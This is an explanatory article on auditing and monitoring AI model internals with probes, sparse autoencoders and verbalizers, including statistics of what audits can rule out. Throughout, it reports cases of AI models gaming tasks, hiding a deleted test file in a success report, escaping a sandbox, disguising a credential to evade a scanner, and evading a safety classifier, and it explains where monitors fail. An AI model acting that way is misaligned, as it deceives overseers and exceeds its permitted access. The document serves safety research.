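# Offline auditing and runtime monitoring of AI model internals

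## What it means to inspect a model before release or while it runs

A large language model takes in text, computes many layers of numbers from it, and uses the last layer to choose what text comes next. Most safety testing consists only of sending prompts and reading the replies, but a developer who holds the model can also examine the numbers in between, through an audit or a monitor. In an audit, an auditor inspects a frozen copy of the model on inputs they choose, before release or between releases. A monitor reads these numbers while the model serves real requests. Audits and monitors use much the same tools but catch different problems, and only a monitor can interrupt a harmful act that is already under way.

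### From tokens to activations

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer, in effect a lookup table, turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard design, in which each layer has two working parts. Self-attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "loan". A small neural network, the MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Residual connections add the output of each part to the vector that came in, so each token's vector is a running total that builds up through the stack. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector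 into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. A model with 50 layers produces 50,000 activations when it processes a request of 1,000 tokens, and the user doesn't see any of them.

The model's weights and the tokens so far determine every activation, apart from rounding error, so these vectors contain no additional facts. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use information theory to explain that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer below it, but a later layer can hold that information in a more usable form. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the picture's raw computer code. The printout contains more information, but a person couldn't read it quickly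 enough to recognize the danger. They also trained a simple classifier at each stage of ResNet-50, a network that names the object in a photograph, to guess the object from that stage's numbers alone. The error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last stage they tested.

A language model likewise computes information about the text as it processes it, and its reply may leave that information out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model received a task that prohibited macros, Python and scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`. Its text did not explain why. Researchers then applied an activation verbalizer, a second model trained to turn activations into short descriptions. The descriptions for that variable's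 tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

This evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, and it did not test whether the content they found influenced the model's behaviour. It does treat a concept that recurs across many tokens as solid evidence that the activations represent that concept. By that kind of reading, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in Anthropic's automated behavioural tests showed recognition that it was being tested, mostly with no sign of this in the text.

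### Probes and their errors

The simplest instrument for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that detects one property. To build one, engineers collect examples with labels (harmful or harmless, say), run them through the frozen model, save the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a formula to them. For a linear probe the formula is

score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain why this is cheap. Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of serving, whereas the activations already exist and the probe adds only its own small sum.

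A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, regards this gap as a main limitation of the method. He cites an experiment in which probes could learn to predict a property even when the models had been trained on data where it was useless for the task. An operator can act on a reliable warning sign whether or not the model uses the information behind it, but an auditor who wants to claim that a model acted *because* it recognised a test needs to intervene in the activations and see what changes.

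A probe outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Take ten cases. Five are harmful, with scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. Five are harmless, with scores of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5 the probe flags four of the five harmful cases, a detection rate of 80%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Moving the threshold changes both rates:

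| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 0% |

Each row is an operating point. Researchers often report a single figure instead, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. The ten cases form 25 such pairs, and the harmful case scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. It measures how well the probe ranks cases without setting a threshold, so a reader cannot work out from it how many false alarms the probe will raise in use. The 0% false-positive rate in the last row may also be misleading, because a single false alarm among the five harmless cases would raise it to 20%.

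Probes were first used to study finished models. Belinkov traces the first studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to find out which grammatical and semantic properties they encoded. A year later Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probes" for their classifiers and compared them to thermometers, because they take readings at many points without changing the model. In 2024 a conference abstract, *Activation Monitoring*, proposed using probes to monitor deployed language models, on the grounds that they rivalled strong text classifiers in accuracy and made different mistakes. By January 2026 the large developers had taken up the idea. Google had put probes that detect cyber misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system in which a linear probe screens every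 exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. In a trial, the whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, describes probes as moving from analysis tool to deployment tool, and *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes them as increasingly common runtime monitors.

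### Audit, monitor and replay

Suppose a company hosts a coding agent, a model that reads and edits customers' files and runs commands. It handles 1,000,000 tasks a day. Each task takes ten model calls, in which the model receives text and returns its next step, for a total of ten million calls a day. One task in 100,000 is harmful, perhaps because the agent looks for passwords it isn't permitted to use, so there are ten harmful tasks a day and 999,990 harmless ones. If the company scored each task once with the toy probe at a threshold of 0.5, it could expect to catch eight of the ten harmful tasks and raise about 200,000 false alarms. That many false alarms would make the probe useless here, even though it looks respectable on ten balanced cases.

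The company can inspect its agent in an audit or with a monitor. It can also use replay, which means later running logged requests through a frozen copy of the model to recover the activations.

| | Audit | Replay | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs? | The auditor | Users, in the past | Users, now |
| May the inspector alter the model? | Yes, on the copy | Yes, on the copy | No, users depend on its output |
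| How much time is there? | No technical limit | No technical limit | Until the next token or action |
| How many cases? | As many as the auditor can prepare and run | As many logged cases as the budget allows | Potentially all traffic |
| Can harm still be stopped? | Yes, by fixing or withholding the model | Only a repetition | Yes, in the case at hand |

The choice of inputs matters most for rare behaviour. An auditor who drew 10,000 ordinary tasks from the coding agent's traffic would have about a 10% chance of including a harmful one. Real behaviour can be rarer. Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code, and found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million. At that rate, the chance falls to 1% or less. An auditor therefore has to construct situations likely to prompt the behaviour, and can find only what those situations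 bring out. Anthropic concedes that its automated tests had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers, which is where those early versions acted recklessly. A monitor runs during the real sessions, so nobody has to anticipate them.

Nobody is waiting for the frozen copy's answer, so the auditor can run the same prompt a thousand times, search the activations with slower tools such as sparse autoencoders, or add a vector to the activations (steering) and watch how the behaviour changes. A monitor has to produce its result in time to prevent harm. Yu and colleagues built their software for reading internals during serving partly so that operators could cut off a malicious exchange before the model finishes its answer. For an agent, the monitor usually has to act before the tool call, the step at which the model's text becomes a command on a real machine. Anthropic's *Improving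 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that does this. If a model tries to break out of a test environment, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic does not specify whether the classifier reads text or activations.

Replay lets auditors experiment freely on real inputs, but only after the model has already acted on them. Anthropic used it to study Mythos Preview's destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. Researchers took logged internal Claude Code sessions, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times, with and without changes to its activations. Replay requires the company to keep the exact checkpoint (the version of the weights that served the request) and everything the model read, including system instructions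 and tool outputs.

Replay should also feed the logged tokens back into the model instead of having it generate a new answer. Khatri used probes for sentiment and spam on three small open models, comparing runs that differed only in batch size or numerical precision. At most about 0.15% of the probes' verdicts changed when both runs processed the same tokens, but 12.9% changed when rounding differences led the model to generate different tokens.

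Sources use different names for these inspections. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" to mean diagnosis after the fact in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed reward signals. Anthropic uses "offline monitoring" to mean reviewing transcripts after the work is over. Comparing two safety plans therefore requires checking when each inspection happens and whether it can stop anything.

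"Before release" can also be misleading, because a model starts operating when it first acts on real systems, usually inside the company that made it. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review for that deployment, the first of its kind at the company. A few dozen significant incidents followed during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs that other people were running. An audit timed for the public launch would have missed these incidents. Anthropic writes that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally.

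A model can affect real systems even while it is being tested. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, because an outside partner's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

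## What an audit and a monitor can each detect

Auditors can look for problems that nobody has named yet, but they learn only about the inputs they try. A monitor covers every request, but its probes respond only to the properties that engineers trained them on. Suppose the coding agent has a probe for password searches, and the agent starts deleting customers' backups instead. The probe will probably miss this in all of the million daily tasks, because its training examples contained no deleted backups. An auditor who reads a few hundred transcripts might notice the deletions without expecting them, but only if the agent deletes backups during the audit.

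OpenAI has tried this kind of open-ended search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and ran an automated audit over the replies. They report that this audit would have exposed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The test was retrospective, so the researchers already knew there was something to find.

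### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests of the coding agent, drawn at random from the tasks it will face in use, and none of them ends in harm. If the true rate of harmful tasks is p, a single test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

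(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. They credit the rule to Hanley and apply it when n is above 30.

With 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%. Multiplying this limit by the number of tasks converts it to a number of harmful tasks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same method to turn a failure rate into an expected number of failures. At 1,000,000 tasks a day, a clean audit is compatible with up to 300 harmful tasks a day. The agent in the example produces ten. Lowering the limit to ten a day would take 300,000 clean tests, and lowering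 it to one a day would take three million.

The limit also holds only if the auditor recognises every harmful result. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), or 375 harmful tasks a day.

Auditors who hold the model can do better than 3/n for a failure they can name. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small open model to compare secret tokens safely. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically produced no failure, which gave only an upper limit on the failure rate. They therefore compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the safety training, and applied the difference in reverse until the failure became common enough to count. They then used the results to calculate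 the original model's failure rate. Across 41 test targets, 37 estimates fell within a factor of three of the directly measured reference values. About 1,000 labelled runs, plus an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, were enough for rates down to about one in 100,000, which is the coding agent's rate. The auditor has to specify the failure and the prompts in advance, and needs both versions of the model.

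In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times more queries than they had tested.

Auditors can estimate the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure they have not seen before. Li, Hays and colleagues did this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), using 5,001 real coding-agent sessions whose failures they sorted into 538 types. The chance started at about 15%, and their method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10%. That is slow, although the method counts any concrete failure, however minor. Their upper bound on the chance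 remains valid if the developer checks it after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough, whereas the 3/n rule assumes that the auditor fixed n beforehand. Neither method accounts for severity. Li and colleagues concede that sampling cannot bound the expected harm from a failure that is too rare to appear in the sample and whose damage has no upper limit.

### When the tests differ from real use

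The 3/n limit applies only to the kind of traffic that was tested. Suppose 1% of the coding agent's tasks are very long sessions, and 1% of those end in harm, which makes 100 harmful tasks a day. An auditor who tests only short tasks could run a million of them without a failure and calculate a limit of three a day. More short tests would lower the calculated limit without changing the real rate.

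An auditor who knows how the tests differ from real use can correct for it. Li and colleagues weight each result by the input's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. If long sessions make up half the tests but 1% of real use, a failure in one of them gets a weight of 1/50. The correction works only if the auditor knows these ratios and the ratios have an upper limit. The second condition fails if users bring a kind of task that the auditor never tries.

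Developers often choose unrepresentative inputs on purpose, because hard cases expose more failures, but such tests predict failure rates poorly. Williams and colleagues compared their replayed conversations with one of OpenAI's standard test sets, made up of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half from one model to the next, the standard set predicted the direction of the change correctly in 54% of cases, and the replayed conversations in 92%.

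Using real conversations did not eliminate prediction error. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that did not behave as they do in production. They estimate that with a perfect environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Anyone who applies the 3/n rule to simulated tasks should therefore check how closely the tools matched the real ones, as well as where the prompts came from.

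Outside auditors are in a weaker position because developers usually cannot share private conversations with them, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave less accurate but still informative predictions. Even a good sample becomes less representative over time. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that users change their behaviour in response to a system and find new uses for it. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

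### Safe and harmful agents with identical evidence

Sometimes more testing cannot distinguish a safe deployment from a harmful one, because the evidence that separates them does not exist yet or lies outside the audit. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that tests a rule for issuing temporary data-export permits to doctors on call. In the safe version, a gateway cancels every permit before the next shift. In the harmful version, a separate program keeps some permits active for longer, and a later routing change sends more records from a rare group of patients through sessions that use those permits. The audit record shows the same requests and completed tasks in both versions, and no violations.

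Behera and Payal prove that no decision rule can get around this. Suppose a rule reads the audit record and then approves the agent with probability a, blocks it with probability b, or abstains with probability r. The record looks the same in the safe and the harmful world, so these three probabilities are also the same in both. Approval is the error in the harmful world and blocking is the error in the safe one, which makes the two error rates a and b. Since a + b = 1 − r, the larger of them is at least

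(1 − r)/2

A rule that abstains 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds. A rule that never abstains will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The mathematics is standard, as Behera and Payal say. Their contribution is to apply it to audits of agents and to build a benchmark around it.

The benchmark contains 272 simulated pairs, each with a safe and a harmful version of the same agent update. The updates change who may use a route, how a schedule runs, or how groups share a server. Each pair runs for 50 rounds, and all 13,600 audit inputs match exactly between the two versions. As expected, nine decision rules made the same decisions in both. This confirms that the simulation does not reveal to the rules which version is harmful, but it cannot show how often such pairs occur in real audits.

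Behera and Payal then supplied data from after the update, recording whether harm occurred in each case and which group it affected. They call the program that uses these data a monitor, but it counts outcomes and does not read activations. It approves an agent only when it can confidently place every group's harm rate at or below 15%, blocks the agent when it can confidently place any group's rate above 15%, and otherwise makes no decision. After 1,000 observations, it had blocked 63% of the harmful versions and approved none of the safe ones. By 5,000, it had classified all 272 pairs correctly.

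The method did much worse in a second experiment, which varied the difficulty on purpose. Behera and Payal made the affected group rarer, moved the harm rates closer to the threshold, and discarded half the outcomes in some settings. In 14 of 18 settings, 20,000 observations were not enough to separate safe from harmful reliably, because rare groups supply too few outcomes. A group that makes up 2% of the traffic supplies about 400 of the 20,000. With two groups, their formula then gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, more than the widest gap they tested (10 points). A less cautious formula settled nine of the 18 settings, so the choice of statistics accounts for part of the failure. The method also assumes that each group's harm rate stays constant and that outcomes do not go missing *because* they were harmful.

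Real deployments can be much larger than this benchmark. The coding agent completes 300,000 tasks in about seven hours, which would be enough outcomes to test for rates far below 15%. But someone has to find out which tasks did harm, and by then the harm has happened.

Behera and Payal did not test whether access to the model's internals would change their result. Their theorem covers any record that looks the same in both worlds, whatever it contains. In the hospital example, the two worlds differ in the gateway's settings. The same model receives the same requests and computes the same activations in both, so an auditor could read every activation and still need the gateway's configuration to learn anything about the permits.

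Examining internals can help when two models differ only on the inside. For example, two models may give the same answers on every test while only one computes that it is being tested. Their activations then differ, so the two records no longer match and the theorem no longer applies, but the auditor still has to recognise what the difference means.

Software that serves a model can adjust the scores of possible next tokens before the system picks one. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that for any pattern of replies such software produces, another model could produce the same pattern without any adjustment. Someone who sees only replies therefore cannot tell whether a bias comes from the weights or from the serving software. Running the weights separately and comparing the results could show which. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically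 have this access, while outside researchers typically see only inputs and outputs.

### Which check can see which failure

The table sorts failures into five types by where their cause lies. Its entries are inferred from how audits and monitors work, since none of these studies compares the two on all five types.

| Failure | Audit | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed hidden aim | Best chance, because the cause is in the frozen weights | Only after somebody has identified the aim and trained a probe for it |
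| A rare trigger | Only if the auditor tries the trigger or finds its trace inside the model | Running when the trigger arrives, but needs a probe that responds to what follows |
| User misuse | Shows how the model responds, not who will try it | Best chance, for known kinds of misuse |
| A change caused by tools or long context | Only if the tests reproduce the tools and the length | Covers the real session, if the probe still works on long inputs |
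| A slow drift over many sessions | Invisible in one frozen copy on one set of inputs | Invisible in any single request |

A hidden aim is a goal that the model pursues without stating it. It is part of the weights, so the auditor's frozen copy always contains it. A triggered behaviour is also part of the weights, but it appears only when the model receives a particular input, and a random sample of tasks is unlikely to include a rare trigger. The monitor will process the triggering task when it arrives, but whether it raises an alarm depends on what the model does next. For example, a probe for password searches could catch a search set off by a secret phrase, even if nobody knew about the phrase.

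With misuse, the danger comes from the user, and the model may be working as its developer intended. Auditors can send the model harmful requests and measure how often it complies, but only live traffic shows who is making such requests. Google's probes for cyber misuse in Gemini address this case.

Tools and long sessions are harder to reproduce in a test. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, names extremely long chats as a pattern that evaluations can miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up,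 this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off outside systems), found one, and published its results on GitHub. Tests that ended after half an hour would have missed this escape, however many were run.

In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it disguised the credential. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour, and the company paused access to the model. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and trained this one to remember them better.

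OpenAI then added a system that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI's description of the system doesn't mention activations, so the case is good evidence for monitoring real use but provides no evidence about probes. Probes may not have been needed to detect the disguised credential, because the model openly wrote, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner.

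OpenAI checked the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and it cautions that the model does not always repeat the same actions, partly by chance and partly because the reconstructed environments were imperfect.

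Slow drift can escape both checks because nothing looks wrong at any one moment. The weights stay the same between releases, but users, documents and connected software change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated the system prompts in that time, which makes the comparison less reliable. Suppose the average score of the coding agent's misuse probe doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 over three months. With a threshold of 0.5, the shift may trigger hardly any extra alarms. To notice it, the company has to store the scores and compare them from week to week. It then has to audit the model again on recent traffic to find out what changed.

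## How to audit a model's internals before release

At the end of a task, the coding agent runs software tests, small programs that check whether the customer's code still works, and then writes the customer a report. Suppose an auditor suspects that the agent conceals failed tests by leaving them out of the report.

Anthropic saw something similar while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a test that had been passing. It deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

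Comparing an agent's report with the test log is enough to catch a failure the report left out. Activations can help explain whether the agent overlooked the failure or hid it. An agent that overlooked a failure may only need clearer logs, whereas one that hid a failure may also hide things that no log records. The agent's written reasoning may not settle which happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

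### Write down the hypotheses

The auditor starts by listing the explanations worth separating and what each one predicts.

| Why the agent omits the failure | Activations while it writes the report | Omissions after the auditor suppresses the signs of concealment | Omissions when the customer gets the test log anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overlooked the failure | No sign of the failure | No change | Little change |
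| It judged the failure irrelevant | Signs of the failure, none of concealment | No change | Little change |
| It is hiding the failure | Signs of both | Fewer | Fewer |

The auditor should predict which signals will differ between honest and suspicious sessions before comparing them, or search freely in half of the tasks and check whether the finding holds up in the other half. Some tools offer 100,000 signals, and if the auditor compared the sessions on all of them, about 100 would differ at the one-in-a-thousand level by chance alone.

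### Choose the scenarios

The auditor picks 300 coding tasks and prepares three versions of each. In the clean version, all tests can pass. In the visible-failure version, one test fails for a reason the agent cannot fix, and the failure appears in the log. The hidden-failure version has the same failing test, but its result is left out of the log, so the agent cannot know that it failed. Since the three versions share the same task, a difference in activations between them is unlikely to come from the subject matter.

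The tasks should come from real sessions where customers allow it, because models often recognise standard tests. Anthropic found internal signs of such recognition on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

Suppose the agent leaves the failure out of its report in 60 of the 300 visible-failure sessions and discloses it in the other 240. The rest of the audit is meant to explain those 60 omissions.

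### Collect the activations

The auditor runs all 900 sessions on the frozen checkpoint and saves the activations. If each activation has 8,000 two-byte numbers and a session has 50,000 tokens, one layer takes 0.8 gigabytes per session, or 720 gigabytes for the whole set. Fifty layers would take 36 terabytes. Saving only one or two layers along with the tokens takes less storage, and the auditor can recompute other layers when needed.

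Anthropic trained its main reading tool for Mythos Preview on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The position in the text matters too. The auditor of the coding agent would look at the log line that shows the failure, the agent's reasoning, and the point just before the report begins. Anthropic often reads the marker that opens the model's turn, because the model tends to store information about its upcoming response there.

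### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation mixes many pieces of information, so its individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in one activation, h, and rewrites it as a short list of active features. In its common form, an encoder computes a strength for every feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

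ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and the constants b are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The list of strengths, f, is much longer than h, but almost all of its entries are zero. Each feature's column in W_dec is a direction in the space of activations. If only two features are active, with strengths 3 and 2, the rebuilt activation is three times the first direction plus twice the second, plus b_dec.

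Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation from only a few features. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but less accurate reconstructions. Engineers also fix the length of the columns in W_dec. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the feature strengths and lengthening the columns.

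The features come without names. A researcher or another model reads the passages where a feature is most active, checks which output words it makes more likely, and guesses a label. A feature labeled "deception" may respond to any text about deception, including a novel in the model's input.

The SAE may also have no feature for the concept in question. When Mythos Preview deleted the test file, a feature for self-aware rule-breaking became active, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of being graded. A different tool indicated such awareness on about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic trusts the second result and suspects that its SAE may have been too small to learn the feature. So if the SAE shows no sign of concealment in the coding agent, that is only weak evidence that the agent is honest.

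### Anthropic's scan of training transcripts

Auditors can also use SAE features to search a large collection of transcripts for problems to investigate. Anthropic did this during the training of Mythos Preview, at a scale it had not tried before. Its staff listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception and distress. An automated pipeline then built pairs of contrasting examples to find the matching features, and researchers added other features they had noticed in individual transcripts.

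The pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's maximum value in each one. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline dropped groups with an uninteresting explanation, such as the model writing fiction about the feature's concept, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

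The sorting is necessary because each feature's threshold flags 1% of ordinary transcripts, so with 50 independent features, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, would exceed at least one threshold. The figure is lower for related features, which often flag the same transcripts. Long transcripts have more chances to reach a high maximum, so an auditor who copies the method should calibrate it on transcripts similar in length to those being audited.

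A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged a session in which Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score, and found them. In another session, the model had to delete files but had no tool for it because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model considered emptying them. The solution was valid, so a check of the result alone would have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as wrong.

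Anthropic fixed some of the training problems the scan found. It never used the feature values as a training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to suppress the features while keeping the behaviour. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many problems the scan missed.

### Directions from contrasting pairs

An auditor who lacks a suitable SAE feature can build a direction from examples. Each pair consists of two texts that differ, ideally, only in the property of interest. The auditor runs both through the model and subtracts the average activations:

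v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

The dot product h · v gives a score for any new activation h, so v works as a simple probe. The auditor can later use the same vector for steering.

Poorly chosen pairs produce a direction for the wrong thing. If the auditor contrasts reports that hide a failed test with reports that admit it, only the honest reports contain the word "failed", so the direction may detect only that word. A better pair uses the same failed test and the same incomplete report in both sessions, but in one session the customer says beforehand that the report need not include this test. Leaving out the test is then concealment only in the other session. There, the customer gives permission to leave out something irrelevant, such as file sizes, so that both sessions contain a similar sentence.

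The auditor should then test the direction on material unlike the examples that produced it. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* presents nine tasks for tools that analyse models' written reasoning. Each task has a second test set that differs from the training data, to expose methods that have learned accidental cues. Even a reasonable set of pairs can give a poor probe. Anthropic contrasted prompts that called a situation a test with prompts that described the same situation without saying so, and found the resulting probe "somewhat noisy". The probe agreed only weakly with the company's other measure of test awareness.

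### Translating activations into text

That other measure came from the activation verbalizer, the model that puts activations into words. Researchers cannot train a verbalizer on correct descriptions of activations because nobody knows what those are. Anthropic instead uses a natural language autoencoder, which adds a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

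A description can receive that reward and still contain false details or omit what the auditor most wants to know. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, an experiment on a personal blog, found that descriptions could name something that had influenced a model's answer but did not show whether it had changed the answer. The second model rebuilt the activation no better when the experimenter added a sentence saying the influence had changed the answer than when the added sentence said it had not.

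The same experiment casts doubt on using a language model to read these descriptions. The experimenter planted the same word in every description from a case where the influence had changed the answer, and in no others, but the language model grading the descriptions did not detect it. Auditors who use a model as a reader should also plant a few such words, and should read a sample of the descriptions themselves.

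Verbalizers help auditors decide where to look next. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and a verbalizer's descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a ranked list of words instead of a description. It does not need a second model. Researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ would alter the last layer's vectors, at the same token and at later ones. Mathematicians call the table of these effects a Jacobian. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

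J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h from that layer, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the model's output weight matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into values that add up to 1. The top tokens on the list are those that the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that occur only in one context.

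When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it just shows the next word. It also captures only part of what the model computes. With that part suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with complex internal reasoning. The lens might therefore show nothing if the coding agent left out failures from habit, without internal deliberation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims also held for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. According to the review,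 the lens will probably be useful but limited in practice, for example for generating hypotheses during an audit.

### Compare the signs

The tools can give different impressions of the same episode. In one Anthropic case, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a workaround that left an opening for the user to add the setting later. Active SAE features for evasion and secrecy made this look like deliberate deception, but the verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check and did not show that the model considered this wrong.

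The timing of a sign also matters. In another case, Mythos Preview was not supposed to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became strongly active once it had seen the answer. It then submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error around it to avoid suspicion.

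For the coding agent, the auditor sets a threshold on the concealment score that only 1% of the clean sessions exceed. The hypothesis would be supported if, for example, the score exceeded this threshold in 45 of the 60 sessions where the agent omitted a failure from its report, but in only 12 of the 240 where it disclosed the failure and 3 of the 300 where it could not see one. If the score were just as high in the sessions with honest reports, the direction would probably be tracking the failure itself rather than its concealment, and the hypothesis would lose its main evidence.

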